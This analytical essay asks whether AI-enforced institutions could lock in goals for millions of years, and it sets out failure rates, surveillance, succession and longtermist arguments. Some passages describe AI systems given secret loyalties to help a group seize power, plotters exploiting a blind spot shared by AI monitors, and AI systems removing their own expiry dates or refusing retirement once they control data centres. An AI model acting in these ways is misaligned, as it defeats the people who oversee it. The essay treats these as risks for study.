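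Insiders have historically been the greatest danger to rulers. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them, popular uprisings 11% and foreign intervention 5%. In the scenario Finnveden and colleagues describe, aligned AI systems replace the soldiers and security forces, so no essential supporter could launch a coup or stand aside while others did. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that military leaders have sometimes resisted orders they thought unjust, and that autonomous weapons would weaken this check on dictators.

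Replacing soldiers with AI systems gives some of the soldiers' power to whoever trains those systems. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties that would pass ordinary tests and later help that person seize power. The institution could search for such loyalties with the tests and inspections it uses against goal drift. But the founders' engineers could have planted a secret loyalty in the system that runs those tests before the institution existed.

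Ordinary citizens might also rebel. In the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, AI systems do all the essential work, so people can't bring it down with a strike. They would have to attack it, and the institution could in principle assign an AI system to watch each person constantly. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. For eight billion people, that would be about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7% of today's output. They cite past price declines of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so such a fall might take 8 to 26 years. They also expect AI to make the world much richer, which would make the surveillance easier to afford.

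The watchers wouldn't have to be perfect, because a serious plot takes many steps. If they have a 50% chance of catching each step, a ten-step plot succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. With one plot a day, the institution would fall within a few years on average. If they catch 90% of steps, a plot succeeds once in 10 billion attempts, and the chance that even one succeeds in a million years of daily plots is about 4%. This assumes that the watchers' mistakes are independent. If they all run on the same weights and share a blind spot, plotters who discover it could complete every step unnoticed.

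Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would need far less than constant surveillance of everybody. It would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons that could destroy it or defences that could resist it, and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control, where they could build a rival. They think it probably wouldn't need to control ideas, since people who disagreed with loyal AI systems would have no power over them. The exceptions are arguments that might corrupt the AI systems and technologies that might threaten the institution. They note that the institution could prevent revolution and still let people change the system by voting.

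The institution has to exercise the first kind of control anyway to enforce the weapons ban. Finnveden and colleagues point out that any civilisation that wanted to avoid destruction might need similar surveillance, so not all of this burden comes from lock-in. Controlling space travel is different because the institution would have to stop peaceful settlers who had no interest in weapons, unless it had already taken all the territory they could reach.

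### Unaligned AI, hackers and aliens

Outnumbering opponents helps less when they are AI systems. An aligned AI could watch a much more capable unaligned one prepare an attack without understanding what it was doing. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, perhaps by banning systems more capable than its own. It would then need to monitor research as well as weapons, and the ban would have to work every time, since one successful project might produce a system its monitors couldn't understand.

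The loyal systems might also turn against the institution. Finnveden and colleagues argue that aligned systems would never deliberately destabilise it and could harm it only by accident. This is true by their definition of alignment, but it makes premise 6 depend on premise 5. If one argument convinced all the workers that the founders had been wrong, the rebels would gain the institution's enormous advantage in numbers.

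The authors' main uncertainty about military control is cyberattack. They suspect that some attacks could cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised world but not in a more decentralised one. For example, someone who stole the custodian's key could replace the judge at all five sites as easily as the custodian did. The distance between the sites would offer no protection, because they all accept updates from the same source.

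The institution could wait a year between signing a new judge and installing it, and have the old judge review the new one during that time. It could also keep its most important systems off any network. These measures would defeat many attacks. But an attacker who finds one serious flaw before the defenders do doesn't need an army, so military dominance protects the institution less from such an attacker than from a rebellion.

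Alien civilisations are the only case for which Finnveden and colleagues offer no defence, since aliens could be stronger than the institution when the two first met. They cite models suggesting that we probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. The outcome of an encounter would depend on whether advanced technology favours attack or defence. If nobody could threaten occupied territory, the institution could remain locked in within its own borders.

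Aliens are no threat to a million-year ban, but they are a serious threat over the longer periods the authors also discuss, and the authors consider them the most likely cause of failure over those periods. The authors add that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled all of those galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again.

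### The assumption of dominance

Most of these answers assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military power already backs the institution. Under that assumption, loyal AI systems outnumber all others because the institution controls most of the factories, and no foreign army is strong enough to invade. The assumption is legitimate in an argument about what such an institution could do, but it leaves out the period when an override would be easiest, while the great powers are still negotiating and each has its own AI systems and reasons to suspect the others.

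The multipolar objection is that this period may never end. If several powers keep independent armies and AI systems, any of them can refuse to support the ban or withdraw from it later. In an online discussion of the report, Finnveden agreed that competition between powers could prevent lock-in in practice. He still saw a non-trivial chance that a dominant institution would arise, partly because he had heard no great argument for confidence in any particular alternative.

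Bryan Caplan, quoted by 80,000 Hours, estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He acknowledges that these are guesses, but by his estimates the number of countries changes the risk of this kind of lock-in 250-fold.

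80,000 Hours also expects rivals to resist, which is partly why it gives a leader or group that has the necessary technology and tries to entrench its rule only about a 5% chance of success. This estimate applies less directly to a weapons ban that the major powers had all agreed to. 80,000 Hours also notes that a government could entrench itself within one large country without dominating the world, though it would still have foreign rivals to fear.

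Finnveden and colleagues speculate that AI could help the powers reach agreement. States often fail to make bargains that would benefit them all because none can trust the others to comply later. If they could jointly design AI systems with the goal of enforcing a bargain, and give them enough military force to do so, no state would have to rely on another's promise. But each state would have to be sure that the systems had the agreed goal and no secret loyalty to one of the others. An ordinary arms treaty can survive some cheating, but a state that handed its army to a compromised system might have no way to take it back.

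### How regimes have ended

History suggests that a permanent regime is hard to achieve. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve. The Communist Party held power in Russia from 1917 to 1991, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948.

Empires have lasted somewhat longer. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman found that 41 empires lasted about 220 years on average, with a roughly constant yearly risk of collapse. Ancient Egypt, which a reader of Caplan's offered as an example of what can last without outside pressure, had about thirty dynasties in less than three thousand years. If an institution faced the same yearly risk of collapse as Arbesman's empires and AI removed 99% of it, the institution would last about 22,000 years on average.

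Caplan thinks succession is the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), he argues that to keep up with freer rivals, such a regime has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, which may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with. He concludes that the great danger in technology is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and the great danger in politics is movement towards world government. A dominant institution run by AI would pose both dangers.

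Other evidence suggests that succession matters less. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports on a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime lasted through the following year. However, a regime with those odds at each death would have only about a 50% chance of surviving five deaths.

But a regime can survive while its goals change. Stalin and Mao died in office in those years, and their parties kept power. Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and that Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's figure therefore overstates how well a ruler's goals outlive the ruler, and lock-in has to preserve those goals.

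Longer lives alone would not change much. Sandberg expects ending ageing to add four years to dictators' average of roughly twelve in power. New dictators are at high risk because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. The average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, according to Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo. The explanations he examines include medical advances and better strategies for holding on to power.

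AI would remove some of these causes of change more convincingly than others. A stored AI judge doesn't die or want its children to inherit its office. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan observes that many people join totalitarian parties for the economic benefits, and that leaders gradually shift their attention from remaking human nature to keeping control. AI workers wouldn't repeat that pattern if the founders had successfully aligned them to have no ambitions of their own. But AI doesn't prevent foreign intervention unless the world is also unified.

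Caplan describes another weakness of totalitarian regimes that AI might not fix. People are afraid to report bad news, because warning of a disaster comes close to dissent. He gives the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI inspector needn't fear prison, but if the institution resets every system that questions the founders' judgement, it may erase the warnings it most needs, such as a report that the custodian's key is insecure because the founders designed it badly.

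Finnveden and colleagues argue only that past instability is not strong evidence that future stability is impossible. They are right that an institution run by AI systems would differ in important ways from every past state. But because of that difference, there is no historical record of how often such institutions fail through stolen keys, secret loyalties or flaws that all their workers share.

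### Could change, but never would

Whether an override must be impossible or merely never happen depends on the definition of lock-in. Ord requires that key aspects of the future be almost impossible to change, while Finnveden and colleagues require only that few outcomes remain likely. They judge likelihood from the viewpoint of a very well-informed observer who has seen the histories of millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random.

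Suppose citizens can repeal the weapons ban by a simple majority in a vote held every ten years, and the AI systems will obey the result. The citizens are content, and the observer is nearly certain they will never repeal it. The ban is locked in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition, but apparently not by Ord's, since changing it would take only a vote.

The definitions can also differ when nobody can change a system but its results are unpredictable. If an unalterable machine drew lots every century to decide whether the weapons would be legal, nobody could predict whether the weapons would exist. The lottery would be locked in under both definitions. The ban would not be locked in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition. Under Ord's, the answer depends on whether "key aspects" refers to the lottery or its results.

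Ord's examples are less strict than his definition sounds. One kind of unrecoverable dystopia he discusses is a world whose people want it as it is, although it falls far short of what they could have achieved. They may have every legal power to change it, but the education or technology that keeps them content may also keep them from using that power, and it's unclear whether they then "can" change anything. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this question, but their definition puts a contented democracy in the same category as a population conditioned to obey, and the difference matters to anyone who cares about freedom.

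Premise 6 follows the probability definition because it requires only that nobody overrides the goal, even if somebody could. This makes the premise easier to satisfy in principle, but it would still be very hard to satisfy with human voters. For the ban to have a 90% chance of surviving all 100,000 of these votes in a million years, each vote could have only about a one in a million chance of repealing it. Opinion in real democracies is far less steady than that. A ban that people were free to repeal would probably last that long only if something kept their opinions from changing, which would itself be a form of control.

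### Ending a lock-in on purpose

If error correction helps bad lock-in last, someone might want to weaken that correction deliberately. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in risks, has proposed several ways to do this in AI systems of roughly human level. One is to add random noise to a system's weights while it runs, so that its behaviour changes over time. The organisation also proposes building in an expiry date or a gradual decline in performance, or restarting the system regularly so that it loses what it has learned or has to re-establish its control.

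Injecting errors is the least promising method. The institution's repair software is designed to remove noise that affects one copy, and majority voting would correct noise that affected each copy differently. To have a lasting effect, the noise would have to reach the reference copy or disable the repairs, and anyone with that much access could replace the goal instead. Random changes also wouldn't steer the system toward any particular goal. As Formation Research acknowledges, they would probably make the system less capable in general, and an erratic system in command of an army might be worse than a reliable one.

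Expiry dates are more useful because they force a decision. If the weapons institution had to shut down after fifty years unless its member states voted to renew it, a bad ban would end by default. But an AI system with the goal of enforcing the ban has a reason to remove its expiry date, or to build a successor without one before the date arrives. Formation Research concedes that its idea of a built-in restart fails if the system can modify its own architecture, and the same is true of an expiry date. The states could require the institution's chips to receive a fresh code from outside every year, but an institution that ran its own chip factories could make chips that didn't need one.

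Periodic restarts are the strangest of these proposals, because Finnveden and colleagues recommend almost the same procedure for preserving a goal. Formation Research hopes that a restart would interrupt a system's control and return it to earlier goals that no longer suit the world around it, giving others a chance to act. Finnveden and colleagues treat the earlier state as one that engineers have tested and trust.

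The effect of a restart depends on what it loads and who holds power in the meantime. Suppose the institution restarts one of its five sites each month from the reference copy, while the other four keep command of the army. The restarted site returns with the original goal and loses any doubts it had acquired, so the restart renews the lock-in. Now suppose that all five sites must stop together once every fifty years, and that the member states then take control of the army and decide which system, if any, to start next. This restart can end the lock-in, even if the reference copy is intact, because the member states have both the power and the right to leave the system off.

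If the states routinely approve the same system, each restart renews the lock-in, though the states could still end it. A restart could also end the lock-in by loading a version from before the system learned the goal, but an institution that wanted to preserve the goal is unlikely to keep that version as its reference copy.

Such expiry dates and restarts must therefore be in place and under someone else's control before an institution becomes dominant. Developers of today's AI systems still have that control. Anthropic, for example, could decide when to retire Claude Opus 3 and who could still use it, because the model didn't control the servers it ran on. If an institution's AI systems ran its data centres, chip factories and army, a decision to retire those AI systems would take effect only if they agreed to carry it out.

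## How low the failure rate must be, and what can be known about it

For the weapons ban to last, the institution has to avoid lost data, worldwide disasters, goal drift and overrides every single year. The yearly chances of these failures add up to a total failure rate, and the survival formula gives the highest total that the founders could accept:

| Period | For a 50% chance of lasting | For a 90% chance of lasting |
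|---|---|---|
| A thousand years | 1 in 1,400 per year | 1 in 9,500 per year |
| A million years | 1 in 1.4 million per year | 1 in 9.5 million per year |
| A billion years | 1 in 1.4 billion per year | 1 in 9.5 billion per year |

Because the rates add, the largest one largely determines how long the institution lasts. Suppose that data errors end the ban with a chance of 1 in 10 trillion per year, which is what five copies of every bit would give. Suppose also that the yearly chance is 1 in 10 million for a worldwide disaster, 1 in a million for goal drift and 1 in 100,000 for an override. These last three figures are only illustrations. The total is about 1 in 90,000, so the ban would last 90,000 years on average. The founders could try to improve on this in several ways:

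| What the founders achieve | Gain in average lifetime |
|---|---|
| No data errors at all | 7 hours |
| No worldwide disasters | 820 years |
| No goal drift | 8,900 years |
| Overrides ten times rarer | 386,000 years |

More copies of the data would be a waste of money here. Even if overrides became ten times rarer, the ban would have only a 12% chance of lasting a million years, because drift would be just as large a risk. For a 90% chance, the founders would have to make both overrides and drift almost negligible, since disasters alone would account for nearly all the risk they could allow.

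### How confident the authors are

Finnveden and colleagues don't estimate yearly failure rates, but they call their arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption "solid". They are somewhat less certain that people could align AI systems and keep them aligned, so they would probably worry more about drift than about overrides. However, their case against overrides depends on loyal AI systems, so it is no more solid than their case against drift.

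They think that a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, if it never meets aliens. More cautiously, they conclude that the probability of its being possible should be put at at least 20%. This is the probability that somebody could build a society with a low enough failure rate, not the probability that such a society would last once built.

They are more confident about millions of years on Earth mainly because complete stagnation would be an option. Over billions of years, the institution would also have to leave the Earth, perhaps meet aliens, and survive physical events that nobody has yet predicted. People have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years, and a forecast for the next trillion years covers more than 70 times the universe's current age of about 13 billion years.

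Forecasts about nature are much safer over a million years, because rocks and fossils record what the Earth has done over many such periods. No similar record exists for institutions run by AI, so the extra confidence about a million years depends on whether stagnation would prevent drift and overrides.

### When the argument may be wrong

A calculation that gives a tiny chance of failure is only as good as its assumptions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula. If X is the failure and A means that the argument is sound, then

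P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

The same correction applies to Finnveden's five-copy petabyte, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of any error in a billion years. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the copies don't fail independently, and that an error is then almost certain. The total chance of an error is

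0.0001 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.05 ≈ 5%.

With seven copies, the first term falls to nearly zero, but the total is still 5%. The founders can reduce the total only by making dependence less likely or less harmful. For example, if dependent failures caused an error only a tenth of the time, the total would be about 0.5%.

The 5% figure is an assumption, but serious flaws in papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They regard this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers never need retracting.

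"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes between errors in a theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculations. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers understood the theory but left an important lithium reaction out of their model. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The case for lock-in seems most vulnerable to modelling errors. Shannon's theorem is very unlikely to be wrong, but somebody could easily overlook a way for five data centres to fail together.

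Longer arguments also have more places to go wrong. Ord and colleagues discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider that put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the 2 in a billion bound. Two researchers found a gap in the reasoning after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected argument still put the risk extremely low, so the conclusion of a flawed argument can still be true.

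Independent arguments for the same conclusion help, because the conclusion loses its support only if all of them are flawed. If the founders had three, each with a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in 8,000. Finnveden and colleagues offer several defences against drift, including resets, majority votes and complete stagnation. But all of these assume that the AI systems are already aligned, so a single mistake about alignment could defeat them together.

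Sceptics also have to allow for the possibility that they are wrong. An institution with the failure rate of Arbesman's empires would have practically no chance of lasting a million years. But suppose there is a 10% chance that empires are the wrong comparison, and that in that case an AI-run institution would have a 50% chance of lasting that long. Its overall chance would then be about 5%, even if the chance implied by the empire comparison were almost zero. Doubts about the argument are therefore a reason to avoid near-certainty, whether that such an institution would last or that it would fail.

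Observation can't establish such a low failure rate within any useful time. A thousand years without an institutional failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 330 per year. Establishing a rate of 1 in 9.5 million per year in the same way would take about 28 million years. The founders could test chips, storage and individual AI systems much faster, but they would still need an argument for inferring the whole institution's failure rate from tests of its parts.

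### Failure rates that fall

The institution wouldn't have to achieve its final failure rate at the start, since it could use its first secure decades to become more secure. Finnveden and colleagues add that much of the initial work, such as setting up checks on essential AI systems, might need to be done only once, so further improvements would take few resources. They allow that each improvement might instead take more resources than the last.

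In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls the successful version of this process "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can hold power for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on.

Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the government has a 5% chance of losing power in the first ten years. The chance that it survives for much longer varies enormously with what happens next:

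| How the risk changes | A million years | A billion years | A trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every decade | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |
| 5% in each period, with each period twice as long as the one before | 42% | 25% | 15% |
| The periods double in length and the risk per period halves | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The same, plus a fixed risk of 1 in 10 million per year | 82% | practically zero | practically zero |

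If each period doubles the government's age, it takes only 17 periods to go from ten years to a million. But if each period carries the same risk, the government will still fail eventually. To have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, it has to reduce the risk fast enough that the sum of all future yearly risks is finite. The last row shows that even a very small risk that nobody can reduce eventually cancels the benefit of learning.

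Institutions learn, and an AI-run one could study every mistake it noticed and survived, but it couldn't learn this way from a mistake that ended it. Stagnation would also prevent many discoveries that might have made it safer.

The estimated risk can also fall even if the ban has become no safer. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that if we don't know the failure rate, each year of survival makes a low rate more likely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the ban's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 per year and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100 million. At the founding, the chance of failure in the next year is about 1 in 1,100. If the ban survives for 10,000 years, the lower rate is almost certainly the true one, and the estimated chance of failure in the next year falls to about 1 in 2.4 million.

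At the founding, this ban already had about a 10% chance of lasting a million years, but using the average of the two rates would have put that chance at practically zero. Over very long periods, the chance of lasting therefore depends almost entirely on how likely it is that the failure rate can be extremely low, which is the question behind Finnveden and colleagues' 20% figure.

### Whether the effects of present choices fade

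Philosophers have studied this question because it matters to longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our choices affect the far future. A natural objection is that most effects fade or become unpredictable long before then. Tarsney built a model to find out how quickly they would have to fade for the objection to succeed.

He considers an action that makes the world more likely to be in some good state, and supposes that outside events end the action's influence at a rate r. Some of these events destroy the good state. Others would have brought it about anyway. In both cases, what happens afterwards no longer depends on the action. The chance that the action still matters after t years is exp(−rt), so if humanity stays on Earth, its expected value is

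p × v × ∫ exp(−rt) dt, which is roughly pv/r.

Here p is the increase in the chance of the good state, and v is how much better that state is per year. The integral runs from the start of the far future, which Tarsney puts 1,000 years from now, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

He compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. On his deliberately pessimistic assumptions, work to reduce extinction risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. He supposes that a surviving civilisation would then provide 6 billion years of healthy life every year, so the expected benefit is 0.00012 healthy years for each year the effect lasts. To match the health programmes, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average, so r must be below 0.000000012 per year.

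If humanity settles other star systems, later years are worth far more, and r only has to be below 0.000135, or about 1 in 7,400. Even if humanity stays on Earth, the requirement depends heavily on the other assumptions. If the money reduced the risk 5,000 times as much and future civilisation were 100 times as valuable, an r of 0.006 would be low enough, and the effect would need to last only about 170 years.

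How long the founders' decision to ban the weapons makes a difference also depends on how soon others would have adopted a similar ban without them. Error correction can help the ban last, but it doesn't change how soon that would have happened. Suppose the ban has a 1 in 10 million chance of failing each year, and a world without it would have a 1 in 500 chance each year of adopting an equally lasting one. The founders' decision would then make a difference for only about 500 years on average, even though the ban itself might last for millions.

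Tarsney suspects that r is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because others can more easily undo such reforms or achieve them later. He also doesn't assume that risks fall over time, noting that most of the threats to humanity's survival that worry people today were unimaginable a century ago and that new abilities may bring new threats.

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) doubts that long-run effects decide as many choices as longtermists suppose. According to Riley Harris's *Summary*, Thorstad argues that an action's effects may not persist, or may persist in ways nobody can predict, and that people may be unaware of the options that would do the most good in the long run. Thorstad concludes that longtermism applies to a restricted set of decisions, though perhaps not an empty one.

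A successful lock-in would resolve only some of these doubts. The founders of the weapons ban could expect its effects to persist, but they might be wrong that those effects were good. A ban that also blocked the asteroid fleet, for example, could do great harm for as long as it lasted. Very few people will ever help found such an institution, so even if the case for AI-enforced lock-in is correct, Thorstad's description could still hold for most everyday decisions.

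### How much depends on error correction

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill replies to the view that only extinction has lasting effects. He first questions whether extinction's own effects would last. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually rebuild civilisation. He also gives aliens about a 50% chance of eventually settling our part of the universe if nobody on Earth does. In Tarsney's terms, either event would end the influence of our survival on the future.

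MacAskill then describes several developments that could make other effects last. Error correction matters much more to some of them than to others:

| Development | Why its effects might last | Role of error correction |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions enforced by AGI | AI systems enforce a constitution and reload the original AGI to check for drift | Essential |
| Immortality | The same rulers stay in power | Essential for digital minds only |
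| Designed beings | Each generation chooses the preferences of the next | Helps to copy AI designs exactly |
| Self-modification | People make their own beliefs or preferences permanent | Helps digital people |
| Technological maturity | No new inventions upset society | None |
| Concentration of power | No rivals force the rulers to change | None |
| Dominance of defence over attack | Nobody can conquer what others hold | None |

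Institutions enforced by AGI depend most on error correction, because they need exact copies of the original system. MacAskill's account of these institutions follows that of Finnveden and colleagues, so it has the same weak points.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in our estimates of the future's value by about a third, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. He doesn't claim that lock-in is certain. According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and the two most plausible mechanisms are institutions enforced by AGI and the division of space among groups that can defend what they hold.

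The second of these does not require a stored goal. Attackers would have to find their targets from light years away and then cross that distance, while defenders could put dust clouds in their path or threaten to destroy the resources the attackers wanted. If defence is that much easier, the first groups to claim star systems could keep them indefinitely.

But a group with secure borders can still change its mind, and its descendants can want something else. To preserve its original goal, the group would need something like an AGI-enforced institution, and therefore error correction. Without such an institution, the first division of space would still have lasting effects, because it would determine whose descendants made the later decisions.

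A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's short version of the essay, asked what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values. The reader expected them to fight, and natural selection to determine which survived. Strong defences would prevent much of this. But if attack is easier than defence, error correction can preserve an institution's goal only until a rival destroys the institution.

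### Millions of years, or only long enough

MacAskill's reply requires only that some effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. No goal has to stay exactly the same for a million years, and he accepts that the institutions that cause these effects may change greatly. For example, he thinks it could matter in the long run whether the United States or China became dominant after superintelligence arrived, even if the dominant country's system of government later changed beyond recognition. If that country used a single century of power to decide who settled the stars, its influence could last for billions of years without an archive that preserved its goals for that long.

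The duration that matters also depends on the decision. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. Forming this government would be a mistake. If the 5% loss were temporary, forming it would be worthwhile as long as the loss affected less than a fifth of the future's total value.

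If value is spread evenly over time and civilisation lasts a billion years, the harm must therefore persist for 200 million years to outweigh the benefit. If civilisation lasts only 10,000 years, 2,000 years of harm is enough. A harmful government would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2,900 per year to have an even chance of lasting 2,000 years. That is demanding by the standards of past empires, but it is nearly 500 times the failure rate that would give an even chance of lasting a million years.
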